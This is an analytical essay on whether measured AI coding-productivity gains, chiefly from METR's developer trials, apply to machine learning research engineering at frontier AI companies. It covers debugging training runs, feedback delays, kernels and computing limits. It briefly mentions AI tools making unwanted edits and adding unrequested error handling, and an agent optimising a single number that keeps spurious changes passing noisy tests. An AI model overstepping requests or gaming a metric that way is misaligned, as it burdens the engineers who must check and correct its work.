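Engineers keep changing the code during a long training run. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 deliberate restarts to adjust code or data across ByteDance's training jobs over three months. Deliberate restarts and failures split one job on 1,000 GPUs into 28 runs in ten days. To test a change, engineers repeat the same steps with the old code. If the change was only meant to make training faster, the two loss curves should match bit for bit, and ByteDance's engineers sometimes rewind a run by several steps to check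 this. Earlier tests on small runs will not have caught a bug that appears only at full scale. A restart may also have brought in different machines, so a new fault could come from either the code or the hardware.

In the example, the tests would cost roughly this much:

| Suspect | Test | Time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Read the documents used just before the jump | 1–2 hours | Almost none |
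| Data | Replay 300 steps without those batches | 1.7 hours | $33,000 |
| Numerical precision | Compare gradients in two number formats on 256 GPUs | 2 hours | $1,000 |
| Faulty processor | Stress-test every server | 8 hours | $160,000 |
| Learning rate | Replay 300 steps at a lower rate | 1.7 hours | $33,000 |
| Code change | Replay 300 steps with the old code | 1.7 hours | $33,000 |

Each replay occupies the whole cluster, so the engineer can run only one at a time, and the main run makes no progress meanwhile. It therefore makes sense to read the documents first. One of them is a file of garbled web addresses. The engineer replays the steps without it, the loss stays at 2.0, and the main run continues. Six days later the loss jumps again, this time on normal text.

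The real cause was a GPU that occasionally gave wrong results. Skipping the file seemed to work because the fault was rare. If the fault occurs at random, once every ten days on average, the chance of seeing no fault for t days after a useless fix is e^(−t/10). That is 74% for three days and 55% for six. It takes 30 days, the whole remainder of this run, for the chance to fall to 5%. A restart can also move the job off the bad server by accident, leading the engineer to credit whatever change they made at the same time. Lowering the learning rate would have been even more convincing, since it often makes the loss fall faster for a while, and the slower learning shows up only much later.

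After the second jump, the engineers run the same steps on every server and find one that gives different results. They remove it, replay the steps around the jump on healthy machines, and see no jump. They still have to decide whether to keep the past six days of training, because the chip may have introduced smaller, unnoticed errors. Discarding that work would cost $2.9 million. They test the model on a range of tasks, find no sign of damage, and resume from the last checkpoint before the second jump.

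Most failures are much easier than this. When a failure produces a clear error message, ByteDance's system detects it in about a minute, and finding the source takes 2 to 15 minutes. The company's three-month record lists 19,968 errors from CUDA, the software that programs Nvidia's GPUs, and only 148 cases in which a calculation produced an invalid number. But such a record can include silent failures only if somebody noticed them. Even a failure that produces an error message can have an ambiguous cause. Of 62 cases in which a large job tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use, 41 came from the engineers' code and 21 from the infrastructure.

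Three of the eight participants in Owen's interviews made the same distinction, emphasising that an explicit error may be easier to debug than bad behaviour without one. One said the hard case is when "none of your code's throwing an error anywhere" but the results are mathematically wrong.

### Exploratory analysis

In exploratory analysis, the engineer may not know at the start what would count as an answer. Anthropic says its researchers bring Claude open-ended problems, such as working out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. The difficulty is in making sense of the results, as the computing side of such work is fairly dependable. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that only 6.7% of evaluation jobs in one cluster had errors.

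Suppose a new model scores 58% on a 500-question mathematics test and its predecessor scored 62%, although the new model has a lower loss. An engineer has to find out why, and the drop might be chance. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points, which makes it weak evidence of a real drop. But both models answered the same questions, so the engineer can look at just the 120 that only one model got right. The old model got 70 of these and the new model got 50. That difference of 20 is about 1.8 standard errors, enough to justify reading the answers.

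In 25 of the 70, the new model gave the correct number as a fraction, but the scoring program accepted only decimals. With those answers marked correct, the new model scores 63% and the decline disappears. But the team has used the same scoring program for months, perhaps to choose between training methods, so the engineer now needs to find out which of the earlier comparisons were wrong. The engineer scores the old results again, finds one decision that looks doubtful, and writes a page about it for the team. This work might take two days and produce a short correction to the scoring program and some scripts that nobody will use again.

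The team got an answer from each of these checks within minutes. If the decline had been real, they might next have guessed that the new model's training data contained too little mathematical text. To test that guess, they would have had to train another model, perhaps a small one for a few days, and then judge whether the result would hold for the large one. The time between making a change and learning whether it worked is called the feedback delay. Researchers try to shorten it by shrinking the problem. One of Owen's interviewees reduces something odd in a big model to a very simple example in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results.

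### How staff divide their time

The reweighting formula requires the share of working time that each kind of task took before AI, and there is little public evidence on this. All eight of Owen's participants said that engineering and debugging were time-consuming, whereas planning, though vital, seemed to need relatively little dedicated time. One participant's rough estimate was that debugging takes 70% of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts as debugging, but the share of the job spent coding is unknown.

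Answers also varied by role. Participants who ran large experiments said organising them was a significant challenge, while those who ran small ones barely mentioned it. Senior staff did less engineering and more management. One participant thought an AI that could carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of the job, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six participants stressed communication and seven mentioned studying other people's work, neither of which fits the four kinds above. Only three of the eight worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies. Owen recommends measuring time directly, for instance with screen recordings.

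In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, interviewed 53 employees and analysed 200,000 transcripts of work with its coding agent, according to a summary published by O'Reilly. Employees said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, and that 27% of the work done with AI would not otherwise have happened. These figures show how widely employees used AI, but not how many hours they spent on debugging, infrastructure or analysis. The additional work also makes it harder to infer from what employees do now how they divided their time before AI.

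Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies, including monitoring runs and keeping clusters healthy. The list came from existing literature and brainstorming, so it shows the range of the work but not how long each task takes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and where computing power goes, but not staff hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) considers how researchers allocate their time, among other inputs. However, AI has already changed how researchers spend their days, and data collected now reflect that change.

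Outsiders have trouble finding out how frontier engineers spend their time. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Any precise percentage for the time these engineers spent debugging before AI is therefore largely a guess.

### The trial tasks beside the engineering work

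The table below compares the character of the tasks, which is easier to compare than their shares of the working week. The entries for machine learning are judgements based on the incidents, interviews and worked examples above. Those on code and polish (how clean and well documented the result has to be) have the least evidence, though Owen's participants did distinguish between prototypes, which they write from scratch and keep simple, and performance work, which usually means modifying a mature codebase.

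| | Set exercises | Company tickets | Open-source issues | Experiment infrastructure | Debugging training runs | Distributed training | Exploratory analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Written out in detail | Usually settled by the team | A bug or feature, with some latitude | Mostly clear | Clear symptom, unknown cause | Clear targets for speed and reliability | Often changes along the way |
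| **Duration** | 1–3 hours | Often a few hours, but untimed | About 2 hours | Hours to days | Minutes to several days | Minutes for a hang, months for a redesign | Hours to weeks |
| **Feedback delay** | Seconds | Minutes for tests, longer for review | Minutes for tests, longer for review | Minutes on a small run | Minutes if there is an error message, otherwise up to weeks | Minutes for speed, days or more for model quality | Minutes for a check, weeks for a new model |
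| **Cost of an attempt** | Almost nothing | Usually little | Almost nothing | Low, unless it breaks other people's jobs | Up to tens of thousands of dollars or more | High at full scale | Low until it needs a training run |
| **Test of success** | Automatic tests pass | Tests, review and merging | Tests and a maintainer's review | Runs restart and give matching results | The fault is reproduced, then stays away | Faster or steadier training with no harm to the model | The explanation survives further checks |
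| **Code** | A skeleton file or about 500 lines, unfamiliar | Company code, mostly familiar | 1.1 million lines on average, very familiar | Shared code, partly familiar | Large and changing, plus hardware and outside libraries | Large and specialised | Short new scripts around a larger system |
| **Polish** | Enough to pass the tests | Company standard | High | High, since others rely on it | Low for the diagnosis, high for a lasting fix | High | Low, except for shared tools |

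## The case that trial results apply to machine learning research engineering

Of the four kinds of machine learning work in the table, experiment infrastructure looks most like the work in the trials. The argument that trial results apply to machine learning engineers starts from this similarity. The two jobs can differ, as long as AI changes the time they take by roughly the same proportion.

### Shared tools and skills

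Machine learning engineers mostly program in Python. For example, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source code, lists Python as the main language of GPT-NeoX, a library for training large language models. Like other developers, these engineers use Git, write tests and review each other's pull requests. Their AI tools overlap with those in the trials. Most developers in METR's early-2025 trial chose Claude models, which Anthropic's engineers also use.

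Much of what seems to have slowed METR's developers, such as the AI's unwanted edits and its lack of unwritten knowledge, also had little to do with the subject of their projects. An engineer who maintains the code that launches training runs would have the same problems. If the same causes slow work in both jobs, the time ratios should be similar.

How far this argument applies depends on how much of the job is ordinary programming. In the invented example, where coding took 30% of the engineer's time, the overall ratio could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.98. If coding took 60% of the time and the other figures stayed the same, the range would narrow to between 0.58 and 0.86. The public evidence on how staff divide their time isn't enough to tell which share is closer to the real one.

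### Skilled people on familiar code

Frontier companies employ skilled engineers who work on the same code every day, so a trial of freelancers writing a toy server is a poor guide to them. METR's participants are a better match because they typically had more than a decade of software experience and worked on projects they had helped to build.

When the trial came out, some online commenters argued that its result generalises widely. One thought AI was more likely to slow developers down than to speed them up, except for weak programmers doing routine work that needs little context. This goes further than Becker and colleagues, who write that they don't claim their developers or projects represent a majority, or even the largest single part, of software development. Another commenter argued that anyone interested in AI progress should look at experienced developers anyway, because beginners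 contribute little to it. That is a good reason to prefer METR's sample to a sample of novices.

Familiarity with the code is also an imperfect match. The average participant in METR's trial had worked on their project for about five years, or 59% of its lifetime. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so few of its engineers can have known its code for that long. Since AI slowed METR's developers more on the kinds of task they knew best, engineers at a young company might get more out of the same tools.

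### Measurements against impressions

The main alternative to trial results is self-reports, which were badly wrong in METR's trial. Participants believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%.

The outside forecasters are perhaps more relevant here. The 54 machine learning experts were a mix of professionals from frontier AI companies and academics from leading computer science departments. Becker and colleagues gave them details of the projects and the experiment, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast. Their average forecast was off by 57 points. Their forecasts ranged from no change to an 89% saving, so none of them expected a slowdown, whereas at least one of the economists did. These experts were judging other people's work, but the result is still a reason not to rely on what people in the field believe about AI and productivity.

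METR (2025) considered presenting this gap between belief and measurement, rather than the slowdown, as the trial's main finding. It thought the evidence for the gap was stronger, and expected the gap to appear in more settings than the specific 19% figure. If the true slowdown were at the lower end of the confidence interval, AI would have added only 2% to the time, which is close to no effect, but the participants' belief would still have been wrong by 22 points.

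This is a good reason to distrust self-reports from machine learning engineers, but a much weaker reason to think that their true time ratio is 1.19 or any other number from a trial.

METR has treated the trials as evidence about AI research from the start. In the recruitment notice for the first trial, METR told developers that it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research, and METR (2026) still calls developer productivity an important input to that acceleration. This is a modest claim, because a forecaster can use developers' time ratio as one piece of evidence in an estimate for machine learning engineers without assuming that the two groups have the same ratio.

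### Choosing which result to carry over

Anyone who thinks trial results apply also has to choose a trial, because the results differ so much. The argument from skill and familiarity favours METR's, but METR has run two. The second began in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become more common, and has data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks.

For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI allowed (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these estimates probably understate the true savings because of selection effects among developers and tasks.

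Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown, and the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original 16. Still, the second trial makes it hard to defend applying the original 19% slowdown to engineers who use newer tools. A more plausible version of the view is that machine learning engineers gain about as much as other skilled developers do at the same date.

### Machine learning projects in the METR sample

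The first METR trial also offers some direct evidence, because several of its projects were machine learning libraries. METR sought out such projects by advertising in a Reddit forum on machine learning, searching GitHub for tags such as "llm" and "deep-learning", and listing relevance to AI research as a desirable project feature. The figures below come from the project statistics that Becker and colleagues published.

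| Project | Purpose | Lines of code | Issues with AI allowed | Issues without AI | Share of all 246 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair | Labelling text, for example finding names in it | 60,000 | 12 | 5 | 7% |
| scikit-learn | Standard statistical learning methods | 400,000 | 4 | 7 | 4% |
| GPT-NeoX | Training large language models | 100,000 | 5 | 5 | 4% |
| Hugging Face Transformers | Ready-made models and tools for using them | 2,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
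| Total | | | 22 | 18 | 16% |

The 40 issues from named machine learning libraries are a minimum, because four other developers, who completed 55 issues between them, did not agree to have their projects named. If all 55 came from machine learning projects, machine learning's share of the issues would be 39%. The two Haskell projects supplied 39 issues, so the trial contains about as much evidence on Haskell development as on named machine learning libraries.

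Only work on GPT-NeoX is close to what frontier engineers do. *Training LLMs*, a page by the library's non-profit developer, EleutherAI, says GPT-NeoX can train models as large as GPT-3 across several machines in one cluster. Scikit-learn mostly offers methods that run on an ordinary laptop. Three of the four libraries are also well below the trial's average of 1.1 million lines of code, which matters if large codebases contributed to the slowdown.

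### Why ten issues settle nothing

It would be useful to know whether AI slowed work on GPT-NeoX as it did on the other projects. The public data, which Reinhart (2025) describes in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, include each developer's forecasts and times and whether AI was allowed, but not the name of the project. Developers can still be matched to projects, because no two had the same number of issues with and without AI. Becker and colleagues chart an estimate for each developer, and three-quarters of these show a slowdown, but they publish no combined estimate for the machine learning projects.

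The trial's own confidence interval shows how little such a subset could reveal. Becker and colleagues analysed the logarithm of completion time. From the interval of 2% to 39% and the number of issues in each group, one can work out that the unexplained variation between issues has a standard deviation of about 0.62 on that scale. In other words, it was normal for an issue to take nearly twice as long as its forecast implied, or little more than half as long. With five GPT-NeoX issues in each group:

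standard error = 0.62 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.39

The 95% interval comes from dividing and multiplying the measured ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.39), or about 2.15. If the ten issues gave a time ratio of exactly 1, the interval would run from 0.47 to 2.15, meaning AI could have roughly halved the developer's time or doubled it.

Even when all 40 machine learning issues are combined, the same calculation gives a wide interval, from 0.68 to 1.47 around a measured ratio of 1. The machine learning ratio would have to be about one and a half times the ratio for the other 206 issues, or two-thirds of it, to show a clear difference. The trial could therefore have missed quite a large difference between machine learning projects and the rest.

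All ten GPT-NeoX issues came from one person, and each of the other three libraries also had a single participant. More issues from the same developer would narrow the interval, but they would not show whether the result came from the project or from that developer's way of using AI.

Reinhart suggests a statistical model that lets the effect of AI vary by developer. It would estimate each developer's effect by combining their own results with the average for everyone, with more weight on the average when the developer has few tasks. If developers' true ratios typically differ from the average by about 20%, the GPT-NeoX developer's own ten issues would determine only about a fifth of that person's estimate. The rest would come from developers who mostly worked on other things.

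*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) fitted a model to the second trial to estimate AI's effect on each developer. AI cut the average developer's time by about 7%, and the largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. That suggests some real variation between people, but the paper did not report how certain the individual estimates were or separate machine learning projects from the others.

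### Maintaining a library and running experiments

Even a precise result for GPT-NeoX would mainly describe maintaining a machine learning library. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/gpt-neox issues and pull requests* lists changes to the library from September 2024, a few months before the trial. One removed leftover configuration fields, and another made the monitoring tools consistent. The maintainer explained in Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR's findings* that the issues during the trial ranged from documentation and unit tests to low-level GPU code. Any experienced Python developer would recognise this kind of work, apart from the GPU code.

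Another change in the 2024 list corrected an off-by-one error in the code for training reward models, which score the answers of other models. The error affected which pieces of text the training ignored. A mistake like this may not crash anything, so someone training a reward model might notice only that it performed slightly worse than expected, then spend days suspecting the data or the learning rate before looking at the library. Correcting the error may then take an hour. If the bug had entered the METR trial as an issue for the maintainer, the trial would have timed only the correction, not the search for the cause.

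The rules of the trial also favoured maintenance. METR asked for projects with a list of fairly independent tasks, and developers had to describe each task before the coin flip. Bugs are easy to list in advance, but experiments often aren't, because the result of one decides whether the next is worth doing. The trial also timed only active work, so an afternoon spent waiting for a test run of GPT-NeoX would not have counted.

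Large AI companies need engineers to maintain their own training libraries, and METR's results are probably a reasonable guide for that work if the AI tools are of the same generation. An engineer who uses such a library to find out why a model has stopped improving has a different task, even though the subject and perhaps even the files are the same. The 40 machine learning issues give little reason to expect the same time ratio for that task.

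## The case that trials overstate the gain for machine learning work

Quentin Anthony, the GPT-NeoX maintainer in METR's first trial, also heads model training at Zyphra, which builds language models. After METR published the results in July 2025, Anthony argued that AI tools helped him with routine work but were poor at low-level systems code, the part of his job most specific to machine learning. If other machine learning engineers have the same experience, a time ratio measured on ordinary software overstates how useful AI is to them.

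If trials overstate the gain for machine learning work, machine learning engineers would have lost even more time than the developers in METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. The view matters more for trials that found time savings, such as the 56% for freelancers and the 21% at Google. To support it, a weakness in AI tools has to hinder machine learning engineers more than it hindered the developers in the trials, because the trial results already include its effect on those developers.

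### Code that is rare in training data

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and carries out one calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A training run repeats these calculations so many times that engineers put a lot of work into making kernels fast. AI models learn to program mainly from existing code, which includes few kernels. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, reports that CUDA code makes up less than 0.01% of The Stack, a large collection of public code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) estimates that there are at most thousands of production-quality kernels, compared with millions of examples of ordinary Python or Java. *ConCuR* (Kong, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that most good kernels are also company property.

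A model learns less from public kernels than it might. *KernelBenchX* (2026) points out that source code doesn't come with a record of how fast it runs, so a model can learn to write something that looks like an efficient kernel without learning what makes it efficient. The HTTP server exercise is nearly the opposite case, because public code contains many small web servers and the program didn't have to meet a speed requirement.

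Anthony's experience fits this explanation. Before the trial, he forecast large savings on documentation and small ones on kernels. In his interview with Engineering Enablement, he said the models were also "really bad at" code for distributed training. The kernels they wrote for him were long, messy and somewhat worse than they should have been. He blamed a lack of data and said models did much better when he first showed them a similar kernel.

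An engineer can avoid losing time to a tool that is bad at kernels by writing the kernel by hand, but Anthony thinks people often don't switch soon enough. They get used to AI finishing unit tests in one attempt, then spend half an hour trying to get a kernel out of it and are reluctant to accept that the time was wasted. He recommends giving up after 10 to 15 minutes. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* quotes a post in which Anthony compares AI to "a big dopamine shortcut button".

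Even so, Anthony said that AI had sped him up during the trial, and he was shocked to learn that the average participant had slowed down. His ten issues are too few to confirm that it did, and most of the other participants also believed they were faster. But a tool that fails on kernels can easily still speed a person up overall.

If AI cuts the time for tests and documentation by 60% but doesn't speed up kernel work, a maintainer who spends half the time on each would need 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70 of the original time, a saving of 30%. An engineer who spends 80% of the time on kernels and the rest on tests and documentation would need 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.88 of the original time, a saving of 12%. Anthony called the trial "perfectly representative" of his daily work, so by his account it would overstate the gain only for people who do more low-level work than he does.

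There may be few such people. *Kevin* notes that only a limited number of developers can write high-quality kernels, which suggests that most machine learning engineers spend little time on them. However, everyone else can end up waiting for the few who write kernels. Adapting FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, to run efficiently on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs took two years.

Newer tools have weakened this argument. An agent can run a kernel, check its output and time it within seconds, so it can try many versions without having seen many examples. Cursor, which makes the code editor, reports an average speedup of 38% across 235 kernel problems after its agents worked on them for three weeks. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) also describes rapid progress on established GPUs, but finds that data are still scarce for newer kinds of AI chip. The figures on scarcity all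 concern kernels, and the evidence on communication between machines is mostly the experience of individual engineers.

### Private code and unwritten knowledge

One of those engineers is Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who once led AI at Tesla. In October 2025 he released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. He had spent more than a month on it, and in a post quoted by the programmer and AI blogger Simon Willison, he wrote that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex were "net unhelpful".

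In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy concluded from his own experience that AI models were "not very good at code that has never been written before", which is what people try to write when they build new models. He had written his own routine for combining gradients from several GPUs, and the AI models kept trying to replace it with the ready-made component in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. They also added error handling he didn't want and used outdated functions.

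AI did help Karpathy with two other parts of nanochat. One was a program that generates a report, which he considered routine. The other was a new version of the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments a model works with. He wanted it in Rust, a language he didn't know well, but he had a Python version he understood and tests to check the result. Like tasks in the trials, both jobs had a clear goal and plenty of similar public code. Comparing where AI did and didn't help within one project is more informative than a general complaint about AI, although Karpathy did not time any of the work.

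Code at a frontier company is likely to contain many more custom parts than nanochat, and some of the reasons for them are known only to the staff. Anthony said he needed to know GPT-NeoX well to notice when generated code would conflict with another part of it. METR's other developers also had a lot of undocumented knowledge, so the trial already reflects some of this difficulty. But their projects were open source, so earlier versions may have been in the AI models' training data, which is unlikely to include another company's private training code.

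This difference applies to METR's trial and the set exercises, but much less to the company studies. Microsoft's developers also worked on private code, and Copilot still seems to have raised their output.

A frontier company can also give AI access to its code, or train a model on it. Anthony said Nvidia had good in-house models for hardware code, partly because it didn't want to share that code with anyone. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its staff found agents excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments had fewer visitors, and one team stopped holding them. This seems inconsistent with the claim that AI can't work well with private code. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

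### Errors that surface late

Silent failures in training code could cancel out the benefit of faster coding, as a simple calculation shows:

net hours saved per change = s − p × c

The average time AI saves per change is s − pc, where s is the time saved on writing and checking the change, p is the additional chance that a bug gets past the checks because of AI, and c is the time eventually spent on such a bug. Suppose AI saves one hour per change and adds a 5% chance of an undetected bug. If the bug takes two hours to fix, the average saving is 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.9 hours. If it takes a 40-hour week to find, the average is 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1, so the engineer loses an hour per change. This leaves out the cost of the computing power that the faulty run wasted.

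The trials would have missed most of this loss, because they measured time only until the code passed its tests or its review. Bugs that surface later are a problem for all software, but the trials leave out more of the loss when each bug does this much damage.

Engineers can protect themselves by checking AI's work more carefully, which reduces s. In case studies of scientific software, OpenAI found that writing code was becoming less of a constraint and that the bottleneck was now validating the agents' output, which still took human judgement. Validation is likely to be even slower when the only convincing check is another training run.

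This argument is weakest on p. People write silent bugs too, and neither Anthony nor Karpathy compared their own error rate with AI's. An AI tool that reviews training code might catch mistakes the engineer would have missed, which would make p negative. In that case, because errors do more damage in machine learning, AI would be more valuable there than in the trials. Unlike the cost c, which comes from the nature of the work, p depends on the tools and could change with each new model.

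### Waiting for training runs

Suppose an engineer spends 4 hours writing the code for an experiment and then waits 12 hours for a model to train, so the whole cycle takes 16 hours. If AI halves the coding time, the cycle takes 14 hours. The time ratio is 0.5 for the coding but 14 ÷ 16 = 0.875 for the cycle. Even if coding took no time, the cycle would take 12 hours, a ratio of 0.75.

The gain can be smaller still for someone who works office hours. An engineer who starts coding at 9 a.m. and launches the 12-hour run at 1 p.m. gets the result at 1 a.m. With AI, the run starts at 11 a.m. and ends at 11 p.m. Either way, the engineer reads the result the next morning and can't start the next experiment any sooner.

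The obvious reply is that engineers work on other experiments while they wait. Ignoring nights, an engineer with plenty of ideas can launch a new run every 4 hours, keeping three training at once. If AI halves the coding time, the engineer can launch one every 2 hours and get twice as many results, so waiting no longer limits the gain.

But six runs are now training at once, which takes twice as much computing power. If the engineer only has enough for three, a run still finishes every 4 hours, and faster coding produces no more results.

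| How the engineer works | Time between results without AI | Time between results when AI halves coding time |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment at a time | 16 hours | 14 hours |
| Several at once, with as much computing power as needed | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Several at once, with room for three runs | 4 hours | 4 hours |

The reply also fails when each experiment depends on the result of the last one. An engineer tracking down the cause of a jump in the loss often can't choose the next test until the current one has finished. Developers also wait, sometimes for days, for a colleague to review a pull request, but they can usually work on an unrelated issue in the meantime without taking computing power away from anyone.

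There is some evidence that computing power is a real limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The interviews suggested that even with 900 times as much labour, a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably hold back progress. The scenario is extreme, but it illustrates the same point as the last row of the table.

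OpenAI's data show that people use the time they save to run more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as use of the company's coding agent grew. OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so the increase doesn't show what AI would have achieved with a fixed amount of computing power.

A trial can still measure coding time correctly, and a ratio based on active working hours can accurately measure how much labour AI saves. The ratio overstates the gain only if someone uses it to estimate how much sooner experiments will produce results.

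### What has changed since 2025

Karpathy's habits changed soon after his remarks about nanochat. In December 2025 he noticed he was delegating 80% of his code to agents and writing 20% himself, the reverse of his earlier split. By March 2026 he had typed almost no code since December, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). That shows how much he trusted the agents, but he didn't measure how much time they saved him.

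The same month, Karpathy let an agent work alone on improving the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%. In May, Karpathy joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the long first stage of training a model (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026).

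The experiment is strong evidence against a general claim that AI can't do machine learning research engineering, but it avoided most of the difficulties described above. The code was only 630 lines long, the agent had a single number to improve, and it got a result about every four minutes. Karpathy acknowledged that the code at frontier companies is far larger, but called the remaining work "just engineering" and expected every frontier company to do it.

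Anthony's criticism of how AI handles kernels and distributed code, and Karpathy's criticism of agents that couldn't cope with unusual code, therefore need checking against current models. Anthony used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and he expected AI to handle more of these tasks over the following 18 to 36 months. The argument about waiting depends much less on the tools. In September 2026, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, still said that a model that writes far more code than a person "doesn't make you 100X more productive", because research and engineering have other bottlenecks (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

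Newer results also vary within machine learning work, so they don't show AI simply doing ordinary software well and machine learning badly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimated success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

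## The case that trials understate the gain for machine learning work

AI may save more time on several parts of machine learning work than it did in the trials. People who think the trials understate the gain point to monitoring training runs (where OpenAI's agents did well), writing short programs for a single experiment, and working on problems where an agent can measure its own progress. They add that staff at frontier companies have better AI tools than the developers in the trials had, and that those developers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped them most.

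### Short programs that nobody maintains

An engineer who wants to know whether a model does worse on long documents might write 80 lines of code that sort the test results by length and draw a chart. Once the engineer has seen the chart, the code's tidiness no longer matters. By contrast, the large projects in METR's first trial had high standards for contributions, and one project's guidelines for contributors include a note that they "may be a lot to remember".

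The AI tools of early 2025 were particularly weak at meeting such standards. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by themselves in several of the trial's large projects. But the agents typically left out important documentation and tests, or broke the project's style rules. All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean it up.

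Suppose the core of a change to a mature library takes 40 minutes to write without AI, and the tests, documentation and house style take another 60. With AI, the core takes 10 minutes, but the developer then needs 80 minutes to check the code and bring it up to the library's standard. The change takes 90 minutes instead of 100, a time ratio of 0.9. If the same core were written for a throwaway script, 10 minutes of checking might be enough. The script would then take 20 minutes instead of 40, a ratio of 0.5, even though the AI is equally good at writing the code in both cases.

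Throwaway code that only its author will run also doesn't have to wait for review by colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so output rose by less than coding productivity.

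Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large savings on small new projects, and He and colleagues found a bigger rise in output on new projects than on old ones. The argument's weakness is that machine learning engineers may spend little of their time on code for small new projects, and the code for launching and splitting up training runs is certainly not disposable.

A short program can also do lasting damage. In the earlier mathematics test example, the scoring program that rejected fractions may have misled a team for months. An engineer who doesn't polish the code still has to check that the answer is right, which can take longer than writing the code.

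Counting the hours saved on programs that people wrote only because AI made them easy to build can also overstate the gain. METR (2026), in a survey of 349 technical workers, gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data.

### Experiments with a number to improve

Many machine learning experiments aim to improve a single number, such as the loss after a fixed amount of training. An agent can work on this kind of problem with little help. It changes the code, runs it, keeps the change if the number improved, and tries another. Karpathy's agent ran its 700 experiments this way. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a similar task, a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible.

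Open-source issues rarely come with such a number. An agent can run a library's tests as often as needed, but a maintainer decides whether to accept the change and can't review 700 attempts.

Suppose an engineer wants to try 20 changes to a training program, and each takes 15 minutes of attention to write, launch and read. Without AI, that is five hours of work. If the engineer instead spends half an hour instructing an agent and another half hour checking the results, the time ratio is 0.2. The ratio includes only the engineer's labour, not the wait for the training runs. Engineers could already automate a search over numerical settings such as the learning rate. Agents extend the search to changes in the code itself, which used to need a person each time.

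But the number can mislead the agent. An agent that tries 100 useless changes and keeps each one that passes a test with a 5% false positive rate will keep about five of them. A change can also improve the score on one benchmark and make the model worse at everything else. Someone has to catch these mistakes, and there is more to check as the agent runs more experiments. Much of the debugging and exploratory analysis described earlier has no suitable number. When the loss jumps, the engineer can see that something is wrong but needs to find out why.

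### Newer models and more computing power

Both METR trials used AI tools that anyone could buy. Frontier companies also have models they haven't released, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

A better model can make a large difference to research tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that gave participants eight hours of active time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't provide a time ratio, but it suggests that a ratio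 measured with one model can soon be out of date.

Fable 5 is on general release, so other developers can use it too, which makes it weaker support for this view than it seems. A trial would understate the gain for frontier staff in particular only if their internal models were well ahead of the public ones at the time of the trial. Working for an AI company also doesn't guarantee access to the best tools. One developer in METR's first trial, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, wrote that company policy ruled out Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot in that job, and that Google's own tools supported a different codebase first.

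Computing power may be a more lasting advantage. Becker and colleagues note that the models in their trial generated relatively little text, and that generating more might have made them more reliable. A company with its own models can let an engineer run many agents at once, although those agents may use processors that experiments also need.

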